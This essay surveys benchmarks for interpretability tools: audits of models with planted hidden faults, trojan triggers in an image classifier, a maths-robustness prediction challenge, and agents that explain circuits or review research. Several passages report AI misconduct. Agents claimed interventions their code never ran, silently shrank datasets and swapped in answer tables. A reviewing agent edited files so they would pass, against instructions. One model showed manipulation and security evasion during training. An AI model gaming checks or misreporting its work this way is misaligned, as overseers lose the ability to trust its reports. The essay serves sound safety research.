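The artificial training could make audits too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. In some models trained on invented documents, simple tools can reveal what the documents were about. A tool that detects such traces might find nothing in a model whose faults developed gradually.

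This problem affects the black-box tools as well. Having the target continue raw text succeeded in more than 80% of audits of the models trained on documents. Those models had trained on thousands of descriptions of their own behaviour, so they unsurprisingly sometimes reproduced them. A fault that arises by accident comes with no such descriptions. On models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, which had the fewest leaks of this kind, no tool of either type raised success by more than 2.1 points. AuditBench is therefore weak evidence that questioning a model will work better than examining its internals for finding real faults.

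Even within one kind of planted fault, the details of training can affect how much tools for examining a model's internals help. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases. All three tools for internals helped when the bias concerned race, but when it concerned age, steering lowered the investigator's recovery score by 0.21. Among the models with a gender bias, one of the tools revealed less about the bias in those that kept more of the original model's chat quality. This suggests that a planted fault can be harder to find when it does little damage elsewhere, as a realistic one might.

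Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit than real ones. To address this, they vary the training, because nobody knows which recipe produces models most like future ones, and a tool that works across several recipes is less likely to depend on one recipe's side effects. This is sensible, but all four recipes use brief fine-tuning on a single behaviour, so a tool could still succeed on all of them by relying on something they share.

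Zhong and colleagues defend the artificial setting because it supplies exact answers and because they regard failure in such an easy setting as informative. They do not claim that language models store their policies as decision trees. To test whether narrow training had put the autoencoders at a disadvantage, they mixed one part ordinary text or instructions with four parts task data. The autoencoders still did about as well as examples alone. This makes it less likely that narrow training data caused the autoencoders' failure, but the models still learned their rules through brief fine-tuning.

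Some AuditBench models also had a fault that nobody planted. They continued past the end of a reply and invented the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this when they had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for unexpected behaviour. It happened in about 20% of the transcripts, almost all from KTO-trained models, because about 11% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly had a user's message in place of the desired reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate on a follow-up test fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false alarms.

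The researchers found this fault by reading outputs and explained it by checking the training data, without needing to look inside the model. This was an easy case for a black-box method because the fault was visible in ordinary conversations. But accidents like this could give a benchmark more realistic targets, since the developers did not intend the behaviour and later established its cause. Organisers could ask AI companies for faulty model versions that the companies have already diagnosed, and choose faults that appear only in rare circumstances, because questioning is most likely to miss those.

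## Can an explanation be tested by what it predicts or helps people find?

An audit has an obvious measure of success, which is whether the investigator found the fault. Casper wants researchers to judge all interpretability tools by practical results of this kind. In the eleventh post of his Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, he lists three ways a tool can show that it may be useful to engineers:

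1. **Prediction.** It helps someone make new predictions about how a model will handle interesting inputs.
2. **Control.** It guides changes to the model's parameters that alter what the model does.
3. **Replacement.** It helps someone replace the model with a simpler, reverse-engineered system that does the same job.

Replacement is the hardest of these to test on a large model. The 2023 challenges were tests of this type on two small networks, and contestants still recovered only one of the two programs. Nobody can write a simpler program that does everything a language model does, so a realistic test would have to cover one narrow behaviour. Organisers would compare the proposed program's answers with the model's on unseen inputs, and check that the program is simpler than the parts it replaces. Casper considers it fairly easy to check a hypothesis about a network's mechanism. Writing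 the program is harder, and he wants researchers to automate it.

A control test needs inputs where the behaviour should change and others where nothing should, because a crude edit can remove a fault by damaging the whole model. It also needs strong baselines. *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, a talk published by FAR.AI, notes that researchers are often not eager to run the most powerful ones. *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* argues that when a behaviour is easy to elicit and detect, interpretability is unlikely to beat the best ordinary machine-learning methods. This is consistent with the AxBench results, in which prompting steered models far better than changing their internal activity did. A control benchmark would therefore be more informative if it used faults that are hard to trigger, because developers cannot simply collect examples of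 them and train them away.

Prediction is easier to test at a realistic scale because organisers can get the right answers by running the model. The test inputs have to differ from those contestants used to develop their explanations, or contestants could do well just by assuming that the model will behave as it did before.

### Finding trojans in an image classifier

A trojan is a flaw that someone plants in a network so that a particular feature, the trigger, produces a particular wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier and tested which tools helped people work out the triggers. The classifier, ResNet-50, sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. It has about 25 million parameters, fewer than GPT-2 small, but sorting varied photographs is much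 closer to practical use than adding numbers modulo 113.

There were four trojans of each of three kinds:

- **Patch:** the trigger is a small picture pasted onto the photograph.
- **Style:** the trigger is a texture or visual style applied to the whole photograph, such as that of jellybeans.
- **Natural feature:** the trigger is an ordinary object in the scene, such as a fork.

The researchers knew every trigger, so they could grade people's answers. But someone who only measured the network's accuracy on a standard set of photographs could miss a trojan, because the photographs might not contain its trigger. This makes the task similar to looking for an unknown bug.

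The researchers tested nine tools, most of which generate images that push the network towards a chosen label. Each tool produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the tool's objective. For each tool, a separate group of 100 people looked at the selected images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools. The table shows how often they were right, averaged over the four trojans of each kind.

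| Images from | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single tool | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| All nine tools | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
| TABOR, an earlier trojan-detection tool | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The 49% for all nine tools together became the score to beat, although it was not statistically significantly higher than the best single tool's score. On style trojans, people who saw all the images did worse than guessing, probably because the images led them to choose wrong options.

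The averages hide large differences between trojans. With the best single tool, 98% of people recognised the fork, but only 1% did with a close variant of that tool. A study that tested only the fork could have reported success or failure depending on which of the two tools it used.

The results were discouraging for attempts to find faults by studying individual neurons. People were right 37% of the time when they saw feature visualisations of the output neuron for the trojan's wrong label, and 24% of the time when they saw visualisations of inner neurons that contribute to that output. With another version of the method, both figures were 12%. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that images of inner neurons add irrelevant features. The best single tool, which came from research on fooling networks, adjusts an image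 generator until its pictures produce the wrong label, but does not describe what any part of the network computes.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real faults may be much harder to find, because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the output. The eight options also helped people, but an auditor looking for a real fault would have no such list of possible causes.

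The benchmark also lacks a black-box baseline. Forks appear in ordinary photographs, so someone could run a large collection of photographs through the network and look for what the mislabelled ones have in common. This probably would not work for the patches and styles, which ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain. Such a baseline would have shown how much of the 80% on natural features required a special tool.

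### The 2024 competition

Casper's team then turned the benchmark into a competition, which ran from September 2023 to March 2024 as part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants had to beat 49% with a new method for producing pictures or captions. They could also try to identify four more trojans, whose triggers the organisers kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four featured entries.

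| Entry | How it works | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun and others) | Trains an image generator to make patches that produce the wrong label | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs (Nicolson) | Ranks words by how sensitive the network's output is to the concepts they name | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD (Moore and others) | Estimates the trigger, describes it in words and redraws it more realistically | 3 of 4 |
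| Prototype Generation (Tagade and Rumbelow) | Adjusts an image's pixels to match the wrong label, with few assumptions about how the image should look | 3 of 4 |

RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of one of the 2023 tools, set a new record in the survey. A fifth entrant used another of the 2023 tools and found one secret trigger. The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

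In one way, the secret trojans were a better test than the survey, because entrants had to name the trigger without a list of options. MIT CSAIL's rules allowed one guess per trojan. But all four triggers were natural features, the kind people had found easiest in 2023.

Both entries that found all four triggers compared the network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, looked for concepts that affected the trojaned network but not an ordinary network trained on the same dataset. An auditor may be able to do the same if the fault entered late in training and the developer kept an earlier version. If the fault arose gradually, there may be no clean version to compare against. A future competition could score entries with and without access to a clean network.

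According to Casper and colleagues, at least some methods have now helped people identify all the patch and natural-feature trojans, but style trojans remain elusive. They suggest that current tools may be unable to show stylistic triggers clearly, or that members of the public may be unable to recognise them. Testing trained auditors on the same images would help separate these explanations. Casper and colleagues recommend moving on to language models and then to faults in real systems.

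### Will a correct answer survive a change to the problem?

Štefánik and colleagues' AIMO Interpretability Challenge applies the prediction test to language models without planting any faults. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. A high score in it does not show whether a model reasoned soundly or relied on a shortcut that would fail if the problem were slightly different. For each test item in the interpretability challenge, entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right after the change.

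To make changed versions, mathematicians write a symbolic template for each problem. One problem gives a triangle's three side lengths, describes a construction, and asks for m + n, where the fraction m/n is the length of a certain segment. The template replaces the three side lengths with variables, states which values are allowed, and includes a seven-step program that calculates the answer. With sides of 10, 11 and 4, the program gives a segment length of 1250/609, so the answer is 1,859. Organisers can produce as many new versions as they like and know the right answer to each.

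The changes include rewording the problem, renaming its variables, moving it to a different setting, and adding typing errors or irrelevant information. Experts also make subtler edits, and sometimes remove a premise so that the problem has no solution. In the organisers' examples, GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after rewording, and Gemini-3.1 Pro's accuracy on another fell from 60% to 30% after typing errors were added. All the published figures are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each is based on about ten attempts. If so, a fall from six correct answers to three could easily be due to chance.

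The challenge uses 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished. Entrants can train their methods on 150, and the other 30 form a private test set. The organisers plan to use at least eight of the best models from AIMO, and will rank entries separately in the two size tracks. Entrants may use a model's weights, internal activity and output probabilities. Their programs can run for up to an hour per problem on eight graphics processors.

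The definition of success is not fully settled. In the text, Štefánik and colleagues ask whether the model will be correct on all the changed versions, but their formula counts a model as fragile only if it fails on most of them. A model that solves seven versions out of ten would be fragile by the first definition and robust by the second. The organisers intend to leave out unclear cases, which would remove many of these conflicts but also make the test easier than real use, where an auditor cannot skip such cases. The challenge's website, as Štefánik and colleagues presented it in May 2026, describes a third arrangement, in which entrants identify the robust model in a pair.

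The final leaderboard is due on 1 December 2026. In the meantime, the organisers have tested two baselines on a sample of their validation data, using a single eight-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Accuracy | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | |
| Probe on the model's internal state after reading the problem | 58.4% | ±7.5 points |
| Classifier using the model's confidence while it reasons | 69.2% | ±10.1 points |

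The probe barely beat guessing, and its 58.4% score comes from its best layer, which slightly overstates its performance. The confidence signal did better, although the margins overlap. Such signals usually come from the probabilities a model gives its own words, so they are closer to the model's output than to its mechanism.

Two other baselines would make the results easier to interpret. One would predict robustness from the model's identity alone. This might work quite well, because the public data cover every type of model in the private test, and some models are probably more robust than others. The other would reword each problem several times, run the model on every version and check whether its answer changed. The published rules appear to allow this. If it won, it would show that the best way to predict a model's robustness is to test it directly. Štefánik and colleagues assume that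 a model's outward behaviour on the original problem will usually not be enough, but they say that evidence to the contrary would be valuable. Their assumption does not cover the rewording baseline, which also uses the model's behaviour on new versions of the problem.

### How much are 240 test items worth?

Eight models and 30 private problems make 240 test items, if every model solves every original problem. These are not 240 independent tests. Some problems will be fragile for most models, so a method that misjudges a problem for one model will probably misjudge it for others too. If each problem appears m times, and results on the same problem have a correlation of ρ, then n items are worth about

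n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. When ρ is 0, the items are independent. When ρ is 1, all the items for a problem give the same result, and 240 items are worth only 30. Nobody has published the correlation for this challenge, but a moderate value of 0.3 would give

240 / (1 + 7 × 0.3) = 240 / 3.1 ≈ 77.

Suppose an entry is right 60% of the time. With 240 independent items, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points, so the entry would be clearly better than guessing. With the equivalent of 77 items, the margin would be about 11 points, and the result could be luck.

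Štefánik and colleagues plan to calculate confidence intervals by resampling the test examples. If they resample individual items, the intervals will be too narrow because items from the same problem are correlated. They could avoid this by resampling whole problems. Adding more models would hardly improve precision. With 100 models per problem and the same correlation, the 30 problems would yield 3,000 items but only about as much information as 98 independent ones. The challenge needs more private problems, which take a lot of work because mathematicians have to write and check a template for each.

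### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

The AIMO probe did poorly, but other research suggests that internals can help with this kind of prediction when researchers know what to look for. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether language models' answers would be correct. Their tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. They relied on causal variables, which are intermediate results that affect the model's answer when researchers alter them, and used them in two ways:

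- **Counterfactual simulation** checks whether the model has actually computed the key variables for a given input.
- **Value probing** reads the values of those variables and uses them to predict whether the answer will be right.

In the indirect object task, for example, one key variable is the position of the repeated name. Counterfactual simulation would test whether the model still computed that position when given an unfamiliar kind of sentence. If it did not, it would be more likely to output the wrong name.

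Both methods predicted well on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, they beat methods that used internal features without considering whether those features had a causal role. The result on unfamiliar inputs matters more, because developers can estimate a model's accuracy on familiar inputs by testing it. It also gives researchers a practical reason to look for mechanisms, since a feature that merely accompanies correct answers in one setting may not do so in another.

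Researchers can use these methods only if they already have a good idea of the relevant variables. Nobody has a list of the variables that a model uses to solve olympiad geometry, and even for two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues had little success locating the carried 1. An AIMO entrant who wanted to use Huang and colleagues' approach would first have to discover the variables for many different problems.

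Attention patterns are easier to obtain because researchers can record them without altering the model. Štefánik and colleagues cite *Can interpretation predict behavior on unseen data?*, a 2025 paper by Victoria Li and co-authors, as work that looks for signs of generalisation in these patterns. But a pattern can be a useful sign of generalisation without causing it, a caution raised in the earlier comparison of billion-parameter models.

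### Does a good predictor explain anything?

The main objection to scoring explanations by prediction is that a method can predict well without explaining anything. The AIMO confidence signal may indicate that an answer is fragile, but not why it is fragile or how to fix it. If the model's geometry answers happened to be fragile, a probe might predict fragility well by detecting geometry problems. It would then have captured some information about the problems but very little about how the model solves them.

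*State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* points out that even an arbitrarily powerful probe only measures how much information an internal state contains about something. The model may never use that information. In AxBench, a linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but was nearly useless for steering the model.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network in terms of the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms. By that standard, it matters how someone arrived at a prediction. Gao and colleagues, for example, used their knowledge of how the circuit works to predict that their sparse model would fail on long lists. A classifier trained on the model's past mistakes might have predicted the same failures, but only if its training data included some long lists.

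A poor prediction score also doesn't prove that an explanation is false, because a correct explanation may cover only part of the model. The chess network described earlier does look ahead, but someone who knew only this would wrongly predict its move whenever a rule of thumb overrode the calculation. A correct explanation can also add nothing to the score, as may happen in Pando when the example answers already reveal the rule.

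Testing predictions is still a useful way to screen explanations, because researchers can easily be convinced by one that teaches them little about the model. *EIS IV*, another post in Casper's sequence, reviews studies of tools that highlight the parts of an input that supposedly influenced a network's decision. In tests of whether these tools helped predict the network's responses, some usually failed and others succeeded only occasionally. Casper and colleagues' trojan study tested 16 such tools on images that contained the trigger, and most struggled to outperform a program that simply detects edges.

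A reliable predictor of a model's behavior may be enough for someone deciding whether to use the model tomorrow, even if it explains nothing. Someone who wants to repair the model, or rely on it in untested conditions, has more need to understand how it works. A benchmark could serve both by scoring predictions and explanations separately.

When an entrant in the AIMO challenge predicts that renaming a problem's variables will make a model fail, the organisers could also ask which internal part is responsible. They would run the model on the renamed problem, replace that part's value with its value on the original problem, and check whether the model now answers correctly. Replacing randomly chosen parts of the same size would provide a baseline. An entrant who had only found a correlation would probably fail this test.

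The test would be difficult to run because a model may write thousands of words before it answers, and its reasoning on the two versions will soon diverge. After that, there is no obvious way to match values between the two runs. Organisers could begin by replacing values only while the model reads the problem, and only for changes such as renaming, which leave the two texts almost the same length. This would miss any fault that arises later in the reasoning.

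## What changes when AI agents write the explanations?

Benchmarks could draw many more tasks at random if people did not have to write every explanation. An interpretability agent, a language model that runs experiments on another model and writes up the results, is far cheaper than a person. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used one to explain 84 small circuits for a total of between $34 and $148, depending on which commercial language model ran the agent.

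A language model may have been trained on the field's papers, and it can write a convincing explanation without running any experiment. A benchmark for agents therefore has to check that the explanation came from the evidence.

### The agent's loop

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, published in March 2026. It starts from a circuit that other researchers have already found and explains one component at a time:

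1. It records how the component behaves on sample sentences, such as where a head attends.
2. It writes down several hypotheses that would explain this behaviour.
3. It designs experiments to tell the hypotheses apart, including activation patching on sentences it writes itself.
4. It reads the results, then either revises its hypotheses and tries again or gives a final description.

One run concerned head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the Name Mover Heads in the indirect object circuit. The head attended strongly to "Joseph" in a sentence where Gregory was giving something away. The agent proposed five hypotheses, including that the head finds the recipient of a gift and that it merely attends to names near the start of the sentence. It then wrote sentences with other verbs, with the names in a different order and with three people. It concluded that the head promotes the name of the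 person who is not acting, which is close to the published account. It also wrote that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", a claim that none of its experiments had tested.

Haklay and colleagues ran the agent on six published circuits with between 8 and 64 components each. Two of the circuits, from different models, identify indirect objects. The other four predict later years, complete acronyms, name the colours of objects, and track which object is in which box. The agent used its tools about 14 times per component, over four or five rounds. Claude then grouped components that seemed to share a function, and GPT-5 matched each description to a published one.

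The agent's answers often agreed with the published ones, though rarely perfectly. But a much simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed batch of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single pass, without letting it run more experiments.

Either the freedom to design experiments added little, or the scoring could not detect what it added. The second is quite possible because the scoring compares only final answers, so an agent that tests its hypothesis on new kinds of sentence gets no more credit than one that guesses correctly from the first ten examples. The scoring is also lenient in places. In the later-years circuit, the two published groups are the eight attention heads and the four MLP layers, so an agent can get the grouping right without an experiment by separating heads from MLPs.

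### When the published answer is doubtful

Scoring an agent against published explanations assumes those explanations are correct. Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 natural texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

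The label could still be right, since a head may do one job in indirect object sentences and other jobs elsewhere. But an agent graded against an answer key that lists only "previous-token head" would lose marks for a more accurate description.

The box-tracking circuit has a similar problem on a larger scale. According to the published analysis, a group of 40 heads in a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model fetches the correct object. In a re-test on 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object more than half the time, and one did so in 2% of the examples. The label may still be a fair summary of what the group does together, but it is a poor standard for grading explanations of single heads.

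Published analyses can also contradict each other. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, mentions two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but their methods were too inconsistent to compare. An agent that reproduced either paper exactly would have scored full marks when graded against that paper and badly when graded against the other.

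### Memorised circuits

Contamination is the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data. To check for it, Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect object circuit, giving it the circuit's name and one example sentence. The test used a reduced version of the circuit, with 18 of the 26 heads. Without running an experiment or searching the web, Claude identified at least 16 of the 18 by layer and head number and put them in the right groups. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit but wrongly attributed the work to Anthropic.

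The contamination would have been easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analyses, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. Its scores were also imperfect, even though it could have recited most of the answer.

Claude could also make good guesses about circuits it did not recall. It said it did not recognise the box-tracking circuit, but described a plausible algorithm that broadly matched the published one. Researchers have published few circuits, and they reuse a small set of roles, such as copying a word or detecting a repetition. An agent that knows these roles can guess much of a circuit by choosing the one that fits the task.

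To find out whether Claude was using the experimental results at all, the researchers corrupted them. They shuffled each result and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

When α is 0, the agent sees the real data, and when α is 1, it sees only shuffled data. On the indirect object task, accuracy barely changed at moderate noise levels but fell substantially once α passed 0.7. This drop is good evidence that Claude was not simply reciting the circuit, because noise should have made little difference if it had been.

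Accuracy may have held steady at moderate noise because of memory, or because the real pattern was still visible. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the correct name and almost nothing elsewhere. At α = 0.6, the correct name keeps about 0.32, while some random word gets about 0.48. In a single sentence, the random word looks more important. But over ten sentences, the random peak moves around while the smaller one always falls on the correct name, so a careful reader could still find the pattern.

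Claude could also have used the evidence to pick a role from a remembered list, which is much easier than working out an unfamiliar mechanism. That would also explain why its accuracy fell with noise. A better test would label one head's real measurements with another head's number. An agent relying on memory would tend to describe the head whose number it saw.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

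Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The researchers swapped the weights that determine where each head attends and, separately, those that determine what it writes. They measured how much each swap changed the model's next-word probabilities on 40 examples, and used the average of the two changes as the distance between the heads.

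A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all heads. It ranges from −1 to 1. If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, for example, the score is 0.2.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average | Correlation with agreement |
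|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The last column shows whether groupings that scored well also agreed with the published ones. They did on four circuits, but on Pythia-160M there was no relationship. The published groups scored higher than random ones in every case, so the score evidently measures something real. But they never scored above 0.21, which means heads in the same published group are only slightly more interchangeable than heads in different groups.

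The score has other limits. It covers only attention heads, which is why the later-years circuit is missing from the table. It grades only the grouping, not the description, so an agent that grouped the Name Mover Heads correctly but said they detect punctuation would lose no points. Two heads that barely affect the output will also look alike, whatever they do. If contestants knew the score in advance, they could measure the distances and choose the groups that maximise the score without explaining any of them. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept, and its best use may be to choose between several runs of the same agent.

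### Circuits with no published explanation

Khan and colleagues avoided memorised answers by using circuits that nobody had written papers about. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench (June 2026), takes 84 of InterpBench's semi-synthetic networks and leaves out the two that identify indirect objects. The researchers traced each component back to the step of the program that it carries out. This gave them 163 components, each with a short description and one of five role tags:

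- an indicator detects a property of one token
- a mapper transforms the value at each position separately
- a combiner merges two or more signals
- an aggregator summarises several positions, for instance by counting
- a router moves content from one position to another.

Their agent, HyVE, follows much the same loop as Haklay and colleagues' agent, with up to three rounds of hypotheses per component. It receives the tags only after finishing its experiments, so they cannot influence its hypotheses. The table shows its results with four language models and the results of two guessing methods that don't use the network's activity.

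| | Correct role tags | Component descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |
| Always guessing "mapper" | 44% | | | |
| Guessing "mapper" for MLPs and "aggregator" for heads | 64% | | | |

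Guessing can achieve much of the best agent's 79%. Mappers make up 72 of the 163 components, so always choosing that tag gets 44% right. In this benchmark, MLPs are always indicators, mappers or combiners, and heads are always aggregators or routers. Guessing the most common tag for each component type gets 64%, which is only three points below Qwen and about 15 points below the best agent.

The 83% for task descriptions is also less impressive than it looks, because the agent sees five examples of the network's inputs and outputs. If a network turns (2, 4, 6) into (6, 12, 18), an agent might guess that it multiplies each number by the length of the list, without examining any component. HyVE is instructed to trust the examples when they conflict with the mechanism it has found. Khan and colleagues report no score for a model that sees only the examples, which is the black-box baseline this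 measure needs.

A comparison between HyVE and Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, shows why the baseline matters. Running on the same language model, the two described tasks equally accurately on a subset of 31 circuits. But Claude Code performed a causal intervention in only 15 of them. In 12 it observed the network without intervening, and in 4 it never loaded the network.

The component descriptions are a stricter test, and no model scored above 0.59. In the network that calculates the share of x's so far, one agent said the averaging head attends mainly to the x's, but it attends evenly to all the tokens so far. The agent got half credit. It had planned to test its claim by disabling the head, but this would damage the output whichever description was correct.

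Testing was the weak point more generally. The three commercial models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran but tested the hypotheses less directly. Newer models may make fewer coding errors, but badly designed tests are a more serious problem for a benchmark because they can lead to a confident, well-documented explanation that is wrong.

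Avoiding memorised answers limits the suite to small circuits, which have 1.94 components on average and 10 at most. The protection may not last, because the researchers have published the annotations and future language models may train on them. Organisers can compile new programs and train new networks, which takes less effort than finding new circuits in natural models.

### A test on Llama

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, using a circuit for adding three numbers. The circuit has ten components, including four that appear to support the right answer but can each be disabled with almost no loss of accuracy. The researchers kept these four to see whether the agent would mistake them for working parts.

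| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's analysis of one head shows the loop working well. Claude first proposed that the head was a main carrier of the third number. Disabling the head had no effect, so Claude proposed instead that it was a backup. Claude then disabled two other heads that carry the same number, and found that disabling this one as well now caused a large drop in accuracy. A system that could not run a second experiment would probably have missed the head's backup role.

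Gemini wrote the best descriptions of components and tasks for the small networks, but got seven of the ten Llama components wrong, often because it treated a signal that accompanied the answer as a cause of it. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but they do show that a good score on the small networks does not guarantee a good result on a large one.

The answer key for Llama is also less certain. The three-number circuit comes from a 2025 paper that shares an author with Khan and colleagues' study, and Khan's team worked out the components' roles through its own experiments. The 2025 paper appeared after the language models' stated training cut-offs, so the models are less likely to have memorised this circuit than the indirect object circuit.

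### Can language models judge the explanations?

Free-text explanations need a judge, and paying experts to read hundreds of them would cancel out much of the saving from using agents. Khan and colleagues used two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as judges and kept the lower score, reasoning that crediting a false claim does more harm than undervaluing an incomplete one.

They compared the results with the lower of two human scores on 17 components, each described by all four versions of the agent. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

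κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree 90% of the time but would agree 50% of the time by chance, κ is 0.8.

| What they judged | Two humans | Humans and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Component descriptions | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Task descriptions | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Whether the planned experiment tests the hypothesis | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The language models were therefore decent at judging whether a description matched a known answer. The third row is more worrying because two people with machine-learning experience often disagreed about whether an experiment was a proper test, so there was no reliable human standard for a language model to match. A benchmark would need this judgement to reward good research and not just correct answers.

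Taking the lower of the two judges' scores limits favouritism. Each judge rated its own model's task descriptions a little higher than the other judge did. For example, GPT-5.4 scored its own descriptions at 73%, while Gemini scored them at 67%. But if both judges accept the same kind of wrong explanation, the lower score will also be too high.

### Running the code

Judges who read only the final text cannot tell whether the experiments happened. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Tan (2025) argued that the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. He described agents that claimed to have disabled components when their code had not. One "validation" step only checked whether a component's name was on a list.

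Tan's group has since built an agent that reviews such work. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 30 mechanistic interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. The reviewing agent checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, reruns the code, and tries to repeat the study without seeing the original report. It also tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model.

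More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. Many of the faults were minor, such as missing software packages, but some undermined the conclusions. One agent reported strong support for its proposed indirect object circuit, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's original preference for the right name. In another project, disabling the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as disabling random components. A third agent calculated its main score, 0.66, on only the first 20 examples without saying so. The full dataset gave a higher score of 0.72.

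The human projects had faults too. One published repository lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper.

The reviewing agent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of checks. It found 67 of the 87 faults the humans had reported, and reported 51 others. When the researchers either stopped it from running code or let it read only the report, agreement fell to about 45%. Part of that drop is unsurprising, because many of the checks test whether the code works.

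These figures need some caution because the human reviewers were three of the paper's own authors, and only one of them reviewed each project. The 80% is also not corrected for chance. The consistency checks failed about 27% of the time, and two reviewers marking failures at random at that rate would agree about 61% of the time. The 51 extra faults may include some trivial ones, because Bai and colleagues ran the agent three times and counted a failure if any run reported one. In early tests, the agent occasionally edited the files it was reviewing so that they would pass, despite instructions not to, and the researchers had to restrict its access.

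Running an AI agent's code is not enough to check its research. According to a summary by DAIR Academy, Yu and colleagues' *Beyond Execution* (2026) describes research agents whose code runs without errors but does not support their conclusions. Some shrink the dataset without saying so, and others replace a component that failed to learn with a table of answers.

Tan admitted that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the reviewing agent. Organisers could borrow the idea of model organisms and plant known mistakes in sound research projects, such as a mislabelled head, a skipped control or a conclusion that contradicts the project's own table. They could then count how many of these mistakes the agent finds and how many mistakes it reports in unaltered projects.

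## What stands in the way of building and maintaining such a suite?

Bai and colleagues could rerun 30 research projects because they had the code. Nobody outside the leading AI companies can rerun those companies' studies of their own best models. According to NDIF (the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US service that runs large models for researchers), users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot observe or change the calculations in between.

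### Models that outsiders cannot open

Companies do publish some findings about these models' internals. *White-Box Interpretability* summarises what Anthropic disclosed about its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company searched records of the model's training for unusually strong feature activity and found episodes of manipulation, evasion of security measures and rule-breaking. In one episode, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. Outsiders would want to know what else activates that feature, because the neurons Bolukbasi and colleagues studied seemed to mean different things in different collections of text, but only Anthropic can check.

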